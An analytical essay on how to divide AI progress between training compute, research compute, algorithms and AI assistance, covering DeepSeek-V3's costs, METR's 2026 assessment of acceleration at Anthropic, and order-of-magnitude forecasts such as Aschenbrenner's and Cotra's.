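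The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B provides a much better argument. With 2,048 export-restricted chips and about a tenth of the compute, DeepSeek produced a model that did better on most of its own tests. Differences in software between developers can therefore outweigh a tenfold difference in compute, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank or regulate models by training compute. This doesn't show that more compute would have been useless to DeepSeek, which had increased both the size of its model and the amount of training text since V2.

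Amodei replied that V3 was "on-trend at best", given how fast training costs were already falling. He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions, and had been trained 9 to 12 months before his essay. He guessed that costs fell 4× a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have become 3–4× cheaper to train by the time he wrote. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of a factor of two in compute, so he considered a cost about 8× lower than Sonnet's normal.

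The numbers are consistent with this but don't establish it. If "a few tens of millions" means $20–50 million, V3 was 3.6× to 9× cheaper, and most of that range is at or below the expected 8×. Without the factor of two for quality, the expected saving is 3–4×, and V3's saving is at or above that. The factor of two is Amodei's own judgment, and DeepSeek's tests against the October 2024 version of Sonnet were mixed. V3 scored 42.0% to Sonnet's 50.8% on a software engineering benchmark, and 39.2% to Sonnet's 16.0% on AIME. Amodei also runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls on chips, although his estimate that V3 matched American models 7–10 months older is close to Epoch AI's guess that DeepSeek was about six months behind in software.

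Even if Amodei is right that DeepSeek-V3 fits a trend of rapid cost reduction, we can infer little from that about what caused the saving. The saving still came from particular changes, and he calls DeepSeek's improvements to the key-value cache and mixture of experts genuine innovations. He claims that American companies were making comparable gains without publishing them. He expects companies to spend such savings on larger runs, in which case better software would raise the demand for compute.

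Amodei also pointed to DeepSeek's total resources, citing a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the company owned 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. He put their cost at about $1 billion and thought the fleet was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, but he cautioned that the report might be wrong. If it was right, V3's final run used 4% of the chips for two months, and the whole fleet could have provided the same chip-hours in a little over two days.

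### Three costs that people confuse

The argument over V3 lasted as long as it did partly because people used "the cost of the model" for three different things.

| Cost | DeepSeek's figure | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $5.6 million for V3, plus $0.3 million for R1 | Comparing the efficiency of two finished models |
| Research program | Undisclosed; chips reportedly worth about $1 billion | Estimating what it takes to find better methods |
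| Repeating a known result | Close to the final run's cost, plus data and engineering, for a developer that follows DeepSeek's reports | Estimating how soon others can catch up |

Attribution studies mostly use the cost of the final training run, which is the right figure for placing models on a scaling curve. The claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions mistakenly compares DeepSeek's final run with the other companies' whole budgets. Amodei's disclosure allows a comparison between final runs, which shrinks the gap from a factor of hundreds to less than ten.

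The research cost matters because software gains also require compute. DeepSeek's published tests of 8-bit arithmetic, multi-token prediction and load balancing required at least six training runs at about V2's scale, each on 540 billion to a trillion tokens, and several smaller ones. At Zhao and colleagues' figure of 155 billion operations per token for V2, these come to roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of V3's pretraining, and they include only the experiments DeepSeek chose to publish. An analyst who looks only at final runs would credit the gains from these experiments to algorithms and leave out the compute that produced them. Dividing the credit raises the same interaction problem as before, with research compute as an additional input.

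Repeating a known result is cheaper than discovering it because the follower already knows the goal is reachable and often has much of the method. Amodei describes R1 as essentially a replication of o1, made at a time when a little reinforcement learning brought large gains to anyone with a strong base model. Catch-up rates such as Scher's 16× a year measure this kind of saving. The fall in cost from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to V3 is at least partly the same kind of saving, since V3 came later and was no better overall. The whole fall is therefore not a good estimate of how much further the same improvements would have taken Anthropic's next model.

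## Assessments from inside AI companies of what speeds up progress

AI software improves as researchers think of ideas, write code to test them and run the tests on chips. Human work and research compute therefore both contribute, and AI agents now do a growing part of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models all of these as inputs and notes that a shortage of one can hold back the others. Outsiders cannot see how many experiments a company ran or how much of its code AI agents wrote, so the best evidence comes from inside the companies.

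### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR placed a team of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on headcount, AI use, training compute and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3× or 3×. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which headlines such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) did not mention.

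The public part of the evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8×. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1× to 2.9×. With models from all developers included, the figure was only 1.4×. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

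Including unreleased models raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7× to 1.9×, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A one-time jump with the much larger Claude Mythos explains only part of the speedup seen in public models. When dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph with such a jump, the slope after it was still 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier slope. dprkay guesses that the speedup was about 1.5× for much of 2026 and reached 2× only recently.

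METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had seen Anthropic's compute figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, which nobody outside the two organizations can check. Its claim does not rule out a jump in scores from a single unusually large model, which could happen without a lasting change in the growth rate of compute.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If 80% of the extra 0.9× comes from AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

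Most of the reasons for the 80% are not public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the uncertainty. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

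### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why, if AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than 2×. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

If training compute keeps its old growth rate, software has to supply all of the extra progress. To double the growth rate of effective compute, software progress would have to triple its pace if it used to account for half of that growth, or reach 2.5× its old pace if it accounted for two-thirds. Cotra's estimate is the same 2.5–3×, which she widens to 2–3× to allow for uncertainty. Ho and colleagues attributed only 42% of the growth to software, which would require 3.4×. The size of AI's contribution to research therefore depends on the disputed split between compute and software.

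Cotra then assumes that research labor and research compute matter equally, so that software progress rises with the square root of each. If research compute stays on its earlier trend, making progress 2–3× faster takes 4–9 times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which makes new ones harder to find. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates a labor speedup of very roughly 10×. Anthropic employees informally report about 12×.

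Agreement between two rough numbers is not strong evidence, and other self-reports are far lower. When METR (2026) surveyed people in the spring about their use of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4–2 times as much value. Anthropic measured lines of code per engineer per day, which had risen 8× by the second quarter of 2026. It says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The extra code might be worth less partly because researchers may enjoy writing code with AI and so write some that adds nothing to the research, according to a July note from METR (2026).

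A guess in the same note is that total research output would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. That is a third of Cotra's figure, mainly because it concerns how fast research moves rather than how fast overall capability improves, and because it does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

### Research compute as a missing cause

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that Anthropic sped up but thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

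software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work by both people and AI. Labor and compute are each worth more when there is more of the other, since a team with twice as many ideas needs more chips to test them.

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. A sensible company buys research compute until an extra chip-hour is worth only what it costs. By the formula, the value of an extra chip-hour is proportional to (labor / research compute)^0.55, so the AI speedup raises it above the price. To bring it back down to the price, the company must multiply its research compute by K. Software progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, AI supplies 55% of that gain and the added research compute 45%.

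Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credited to AI, giving 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. The table shows the resulting factors if we treat METR's 1.9× as the speedup in software progress.

| Cause | Factor | Share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | 1.33× | 44% |
| Extra research compute | 1.26× | 36% |
| Other causes | 1.14× | 20% |
| Total | 1.9× | 100% |

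The argument depends on Anthropic being able to buy more research compute at a constant price. It probably can't, because the extra chips must come from a tight market or from training and serving customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports Tadepalli's finding that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of an additional chip-hour rises about 2.5× each time research compute doubles. In the formula, that 80% is a share of the acceleration that AI and research compute explain together. If 20% of the whole acceleration is still assigned to other causes, AI would account for about 64% of it.

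Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic was slow to move its chips. For AI to reach the same 80%, the company would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year, which seems unlikely for a decision that leading companies revisit constantly. Some of METR's interviews support the idea that compute mattered. One researcher reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and another credited the speedup to running many more experiments at once.

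There is no public figure for Anthropic's research compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes the cost of serving customers. The table's version of the argument requires research compute to be only about 1.7 times what it would have been on its old path, which is less than five months of growth at 4× a year. An increase of that size could easily go unnoticed in the total.

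Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, written before Tadepalli's post, claims the opposite, that only labor has accelerated and compute growth has not. He concludes from this that a company can double its pace without research compute holding it back, which would rule out the strongest theories of a compute bottleneck. That conclusion is much weaker if Anthropic did expand its research compute, because the company would have relieved the bottleneck by spending more. Neither Tadepalli nor Davidson gives figures for research compute, so the evidence does not settle which of them is right.

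METR and Tadepalli could both be right about the shares. In Tadepalli's model, Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive. Without AI, it would have had neither the extra compute nor the productivity gain, and the whole 80% would disappear. If a government instead held research compute to its old path, Anthropic would lose the 36% and keep the 44%. The 80% is the better number for judging what AI assistance has caused, but Tadepalli is interested in the 36%, which is better for judging what a limit on research compute would do. He argues that the result favors such limits.

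According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration with two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. The second condition is harder to meet if compute that Anthropic bought because of AI counts as a separate input. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it might meet the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the early warning threshold.

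### A reinforcement-learning speedup that arrived late

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a cause of faster progress that involves neither AI assistance nor research compute. In a comment on the METR assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist looks at each company's best ECI scores separately. The industry's speedup in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, was a speedup at OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. The growth rate of Anthropic's scores did not change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible from the public scores alone.

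Each company therefore had one speedup of about 2×, at different times. Nobody credits coding agents for OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4× when all developers are included, since the earlier period would then contain OpenAI's speedup.

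Anthropic had reasoning models well before late 2025, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February of that year, so the theory only works if the gain came from the scale of reinforcement learning and not from its introduction. That fits METR's view that factors other than AI assistance were at work when the acceleration began. Davidson also thinks that reinforcement learning made some of the recent progress easier. One Anthropic researcher whom METR interviewed favored an explanation that Anthropic redacted, except for the description "non-AI factor".

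METR's judgment that AI now drives most of the speedup is the main evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation. METR had seen how much compute Anthropic used for reinforcement learning, while nostalgebraist had not. A speedup can also start for one reason and continue for another. dprkay says reinforcement learning may already take so much of the training budget that its share cannot double again. If so, and if reinforcement learning caused the speedup, Anthropic's progress should slow. If AI assistance is the cause, progress should keep accelerating as the models improve, and OpenAI should show a second speedup too.

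The other possible explanation is hiring. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers grows 1.5–2× a year, but hiring at the same rate as before would explain only the earlier pace of progress.

### What companies can measure about themselves

OpenAI published measurements of its own research in *Research acceleration* on November 18, 2026. The report compares OpenAI's use of agents with the cost of human labor, tracks how researchers divide their time, and finds that the agents' performance is still uneven. An earlier OpenAI graph, as dprkay reads it, shows agent use growing quickly, with daily AI spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile roughly doubling to $7,500 between July 10 and August 15, 2026.

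These are good measures of how much OpenAI relies on agents, but they don't convert easily into a share of progress. Spending $7,500 a day comes to almost $1.9 million over a year of 250 working days, though dprkay assumes the graph uses public prices and OpenAI's real cost is about a tenth of that. Spending is an input to research. High spending suggests researchers find the agents useful, but some of it may go to experiments that nobody would have thought worth running before.

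OpenAI also reports lines of code, the number of experiments and its own version of the ECI as measures of output. Of the three, the ECI measures progress most directly. A company can include unreleased models in such an index, which outsiders cannot do, but AI assistance, research compute or reinforcement learning could each still explain a steeper line. nostalgebraist sees only one speedup in OpenAI's public scores, despite the company's heavy use of agents. That is some evidence against a large effect from AI assistance, although unreleased models could show a different trend, as they did to some extent at Anthropic.

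How strongly AI speeds up research also determines whether progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that this would require each additional ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A rough calculation from the gains engineers report gives about 9% per point since coding agents launched, though the figure has been rising. The doubts about those reports also apply to this calculation.

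The most useful figures that outsiders lack are fairly simple. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. But during METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks more specifically for the shares of research spending that go to people, data, experiments and running AI agents. With those shares going back to 2024, outsiders could see whether Anthropic's research compute rose above its old trend when the acceleration began, and by how much.

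## Forecasts that add up orders of magnitude

Forecasters use the same accounting to predict future progress. They convert the past growth of each input into orders of magnitude (OOMs), add the results and project the total forward.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known forecast of this kind in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

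### Aschenbrenner's count

Aschenbrenner uses the jump from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 as a yardstick, comparing it to the jump from a preschooler to a smart high school student. Training compute grew 3,000× to 10,000×, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). For algorithms he uses a trend of 0.5 OOMs a year, about 3×. Four years at that rate would give 2 OOMs, but he allows for as little as 1, because GPT-3 was mostly a scaled-up GPT-2 and OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022. Compute and algorithms together give 4.5 to 6 OOMs.

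For the period from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, he considers 2 more OOMs of compute very likely and 3 plausible. He expects 1 to 3 OOMs from algorithms, with a best guess of 2. His total is 3 to 6 OOMs, with a best guess of about 5, or 100,000×. He concludes that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is likely.

He leaves a third kind of gain, which he calls "unhobbling", out of the total. Unhobbling means removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for example by training it on human feedback, letting it write out its reasoning, or giving it tools. He finds these gains hard to put on the same scale, but judges them roughly as large as those from compute or algorithms.

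He discusses longer reasoning at more length than any other unhobbling gain. In 2024 a model could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would be equivalent to months of work. In the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs of extra compute during play could replace 1 OOM of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, 4 OOMs more inference compute would replace about 3 OOMs of pretraining compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

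Two trends of 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year add up to 4 OOMs in four years, or 10,000×, which is short of Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs, or 100,000×. Reaching 5 requires the higher compute figure, which he calls only plausible, or an earlier starting date. Counting from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, adds more than a year of growth and closes the gap.

### How the terms have turned out

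| Term | Forecast | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2–3 OOMs above GPT-4 by the end of 2027 | About 1.8 OOMs for Claude Mythos 5, by an outside estimate |
| Largest cluster | About 1 million H100-equivalents around 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–3 OOMs by the end of 2027 | 0.7–1.6 OOMs if published pretraining rates have held |
| Unhobbling | Chatbots become agents like remote coworkers | Agents complete week-long tasks half the time, with weak judgment |

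**Compute.** Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 for Mythos 5, which is 62 times more, a rise of about 0.55 OOMs a year. The largest run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025. Aschenbrenner's rate would have given about 3 × 10^26 by then. If about half of Grok 4's compute was reinforcement learning, as xAI's chart suggests, its pretraining alone took slightly less than his rate predicts. Many of the best models took far less than his rate predicts, since most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP.

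The hardware forecast has held up well. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to have the computing capacity of about a million H100 chips and draw a gigawatt around 2026. The largest data center Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. His forecast of 10 million around 2028 looks harder to reach, since Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January of that year. But he may have underestimated what such a cluster can do. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* found that a data center of the scale expected for 2028 could train a model about 1 OOM larger than he had calculated.

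**Algorithms.** Aschenbrenner's 0.5 OOMs a year is at the high end for pretraining. Erdil and Besiroglu's image classifiers, which he cites as his best data, improved by 0.4 OOMs a year. Over four years, that is 40×, compared with 100× at his rate. Ho and colleagues' rate for language models is 0.43. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments give 0.35 in the first version of their paper and 0.32 in the revision, and Patel and Han's small-scale runs give 0.2, including gains from better data. Anson Ho's guess of 10× a year, or 1 OOM, is much higher, but it includes post-training, which Aschenbrenner counts as unhobbling. Putting the 10× in the algorithms row and then adding unhobbling would count post-training twice.

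**Unhobbling.** This was the most successful part of the forecast. Aschenbrenner suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan, correct their errors and reason for longer. OpenAI released the first reasoning models a few months later, and reasoning training probably added less than 20% to their training compute. The "drop-in remote worker" he expected by 2027 has not arrived, though the forecast has another year to run. When Epoch AI's staff tried the best models on their own work, the models fell short of an employee's standard.

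Compute and pretraining algorithms have together added between 2.5 and 3.4 OOMs so far, so the low end of the 3–6 range seems likely to be reached. The best guess of 5 seems likely to be reached later than forecast. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that the largest pretraining run of 2028 will use about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, 3 OOMs more than GPT-4. If algorithms keep improving at the rates above, the total would reach 4 to 5 OOMs during 2028.

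### Problems with the addition

Adding up OOMs assumes that they are interchangeable. Physical compute accounted for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which is the yardstick. A later jump of the same size that came mostly from better data or reinforcement learning could improve a different set of skills. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a related point about their own total, warning that the measured rates describe what one input adds while the others are also growing, so a forecaster can't extend a single input over many orders of magnitude and expect the same return.

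Adding orders of magnitude (OOMs) also assumes that software would keep improving at the same rate if compute stopped growing. Suppose all software gains grew with scale as fast as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an assumption that overstates the effect. Compute growth of 0.5 OOMs a year would then account for about 0.2 of the 0.5 OOMs a year that Aschenbrenner credits to algorithms. Without that growth, effective compute would rise by about 0.3 OOMs a year instead of 0.5.

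Some terms interfere with each other. For example, sparser mixture-of-experts models, which use a smaller fraction of their experts for each token, save compute but require more training text. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* expects pretraining compute to grow 15× between 2026 and 2028 and sparser models to contribute another factor of 2. Together these would give 30×, but the estimate drops to perhaps 20× because the 2028 model would have only about a quarter of the text it needs. Aschenbrenner anticipated the shortage of text and called it a major source of uncertainty in both directions, but he did not include it in his count.

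Aschenbrenner gives unhobbling no units, which avoids adding incompatible quantities but makes the forecast hard to test. Any result above or below what the base count implies can be attributed to more or less unhobbling than expected. The missing term is also large, since by his own Hex comparison longer reasoning alone could be worth 3 OOMs, as much as the low end of the total he did count.

### The case for using it anyway

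The best defense of adding up orders of magnitude is that a forecast depends much more on the total than on how it is split between inputs. If some of the gain credited to algorithms really came from larger training runs, the total is still right as long as both keep growing together, as they have so far. Measuring future progress against a past jump helps for the same reason, since GPT-4's abilities already reflect how the inputs interacted between 2019 and 2023.

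Aschenbrenner also makes an argument that doesn't require dividing progress among its sources. Nobody knows how much effective compute it would take to automate AI research, so he thinks people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude (OOMs) instead of calendar years. He expects more than 10 OOMs this decade, then much slower growth once spending approaches the limits of what companies and economies can afford. Someone who thought the requirement was equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 20 OOMs would put about half the probability in this decade. The conclusion depends on the range chosen, and it fails if more effective compute doesn't produce the missing ability. But an error of 1 or 2 OOMs in the estimate for any one source wouldn't change it much.

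### A slower count and a faster one

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", written for the funder Open Philanthropy, shows how much the rate of software progress matters. Cotra used biological comparisons, such as the roughly 10^24 FLOP a human brain performs by adulthood, to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Cotra then asked when a developer could afford that much compute. Better software reduces the compute needed, and Cotra assumed the requirement would halve every two to three years, or fall by about 1.3× to 1.4× a year.

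If software halved the requirement every two and a half years, it would cut it 16-fold in a decade, or 1.2 OOMs. At 3× a year it would cut it by 4.8 OOMs. The 3.6 OOM difference equals about seven years of compute growth at Aschenbrenner's rate, so the low assumption pushes the forecast dates much later. That assumption was less strange at the time than it looks now, because Hernandez and Brown had just measured only 1.68× a year for image classifiers. Patel and Han's 1.57× a year is also fairly close to Cotra's rate, but it comes from small training runs and leaves out post-training. A forecast of what developers can build has to include larger runs and post-training.

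MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate much faster growth by including a number for post-training. They multiply 4.5× a year from training compute, 3× from pretraining algorithms and 3× from post-training, and conclude that the best models improve as if physical compute were growing more than 30× a year. The product is about 40×, or 1.6 OOMs a year, compared with Aschenbrenner's 1.0 before unhobbling. Most of the difference comes from the post-training term, which is Anthropic's informal estimate. Excluding it lowers their total for GPT-2 to GPT-4 from about 7 OOMs to 5–6, close to Aschenbrenner's.

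MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training compute to grow another 10,000× before it reaches limits such as the supply of power. They expect software progress to keep its present ratio to compute growth, which gives about another 1,000×. Effective compute then rises ten million-fold in a decade, or 5× a year, less than half the present pace excluding post-training. Unlike simply adding up current trends, this method lets software progress slow when compute growth does. In a faster scenario, AI systems improve their own software, which multiplies effective compute by another million. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the result as a trillion-fold, although their two factors multiply to ten trillion.

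They also use the total to estimate how fast the "AI population" could grow if developers used every gain to run more copies of a model, but they incorrectly convert OOMs of training into OOMs of inference. They assume that 10× more effective training compute cuts the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability by 10×, and multiply by 2.5× growth in inference compute to get 25× a year. But one of their footnotes derives a different rule, in which halving the compute needed to run a model takes 4× more effective training compute. By that rule, 10× more effective training compute cuts the compute needed to run the model by only about 3.2×, and the population grows 8× a year. They support the higher figure with a 500-fold price drop in less than three years for one level of performance on MMLU, but part of that drop came from cheaper chips.

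### When everything depends on compute

Whitfill and colleagues replace the independent terms with two linked equations:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth of research compute

The growth rates are logarithmic, so they can be given in orders of magnitude per year. γ measures how much the time horizon grows with effective compute. λ measures how strongly research compute speeds up the search for better algorithms, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The estimate of γ from the Llama and Qwen model families is about 0.454, so ten times the training compute with the same methods lengthens the time horizon about 2.8×. A separate estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95. If training and research compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows at 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89, times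 that rate.

In this model, about half of the growth comes directly from training compute and half through algorithms, but algorithmic progress also depends on compute. Capping both kinds of compute would therefore stop all growth, which is why a compute slowdown delays milestones so much. In the projection that puts month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, the same tasks reach 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies. The delays grow if returns to compute diminish, as the data weakly suggest. The 50% time horizon would then reach a week seven years behind the trend instead of two.

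Adding researchers' labor to the model changes the result only a little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation counts only human labor. If AI agents made effective research labor grow 5× a year, the same equations would give a cut of about a third. The model also assumes that a software intelligence explosion cannot happen, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge.

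Some of the forecast dates have already turned out to be too late. With a doubling time of seven months, GPT-5's horizon of about three hours in August 2025 would have grown to a working week in late 2027, but models had reportedly reached a week by November 2026. A month is two more doublings, so even at the seven-month pace models would reach it in early 2028, about when OpenAI's compute growth is supposed to slow.

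The early arrival casts doubt on a fixed ratio between the growth rates of time horizons and compute. Before 2024, both grew 3–4× a year. Since then, time horizons have grown about 10× a year and frontier training compute about 5×. Something other than faster compute growth raised the ratio, probably reinforcement learning at first and perhaps AI assistance later.

The prediction about slowdowns remains untested because growth in compute has not slowed yet, though it may soon. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and runs cannot keep getting longer. Without that third, growth of 5× a year would fall to about 3×, and the model would predict that time horizons grow a third more slowly.

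### Forecasts from pretraining compute alone

Many people forecast more simply, by extending a line through capability and pretraining compute. We can test this on OpenAI's o3, released about two years after GPT-4. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes, and Epoch AI estimates that o3 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Before 2024, time horizons and compute grew at about the same rate, so a forecaster would have expected o3's horizon to be less than about 12 minutes. That trend already includes the software gains that accompanied compute growth. The slope of 0.454, which holds software fixed, predicts an even shorter horizon.

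| Forecast for o3 | Compute relative to GPT-4 | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Same software as GPT-4 | 3× | 7 minutes |
| Pre-2024 relation | 3× | 12 minutes |
| Pre-2024 relation, compute on the 5×-a-year trend | about 30× | 2 hours |
| Actual | under 3× | 1.5 hours |

With the right compute figure, the forecast is too low by a factor of at least seven. The third row comes close only because it assumes a training run ten times larger than the real one. To a forecaster who had extended the old compute trend, o3 would have seemed to confirm the forecast, even though the forecaster was wrong about how OpenAI made it. The relation is rough because Whitfill and colleagues measured it for OpenAI's total research compute, not for individual models, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold miss.

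The capability index gives a similar result. Before April 2024 the best ECI score rose about 8 points a year while training compute grew 0.7 OOMs a year, or about 11 points per OOM. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024. If compute had stayed on trend and nothing else had changed, the best model in September 2026 would have scored about 148. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, and GPT-5 had already reached 150 a year earlier. At 11 points per OOM, reaching 166 would have taken about 1,400 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute, far more than any known run. The extrapolation failed because it left out reasoning. For models without reasoning, which have gained 6 points a year since September 2024, it was only slightly too high.

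Compute forecasts based on model names failed too. Each new GPT model had used about 100 times as much compute as the last, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expected GPT-6 to take about 10^29 FLOP. A data center equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, running at 40% utilization for 100 days, could supply only about 10^28. They used the 10^29 figure to argue that if GPT-6 matched a human, its training would be 100,000 times less efficient than human learning. With a run that today's largest data center could support, the gap would be at most 10,000-fold, leaving less room for software to improve before it reached human efficiency.

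### Mistaking a one-time gain for a rate

After 2024, forecasters could make the opposite mistake by assuming the gain from reasoning training would repeat every year. A 10× gain within a year looks like growth of 1 OOM a year. If it happens only once, a forecaster who counts it in each of three years estimates a 1,000× gain from software and overstates effective compute by 2 OOMs, about four years of compute growth at Aschenbrenner's rate.

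Forecasts of time horizons depend heavily on whether the recent doubling time of 3.5 months lasts. At that pace, a horizon of one working week would grow to about 1,250 weeks, or roughly 24 years, in three years. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the horizon would reach 35 weeks.

*METR Time Horizons* avoids the mistake by plotting both trend lines and forecasting a return to the slower one. It also notes that time horizons, effective compute and AI companies' revenue were all growing about 10× a year, and says the match is probably a coincidence. That caution is reasonable, because treating the match as a law would mean assuming that horizons rise one-for-one with effective compute, which is more than twice the effect Whitfill and colleagues measured.

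A single very large training run can cause the same confusion. In spring 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's first Mythos model seemed to make six months of progress in two on the company's own capability index. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times larger. Todd thought the jump was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in compute, which brings future gains forward without lastingly raising the rate of progress.

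METR later found in its work at Anthropic that a one-time jump explains only part of the company's speedup, so Todd's explanation now looks incomplete. The industry's faster trend has also lasted. As of November 2026, the best ECI score had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and the reported doubling time for time horizons was still 3.6 months. The first reasoning models alone can't explain more than two years at that pace, but a series of one-time gains could. Developers moved from small amounts of reinforcement learning to large ones, then to much larger base models and heavy use of AI agents in research. Forecasters who extend the current trend are assuming that developers will keep finding gains of that size.
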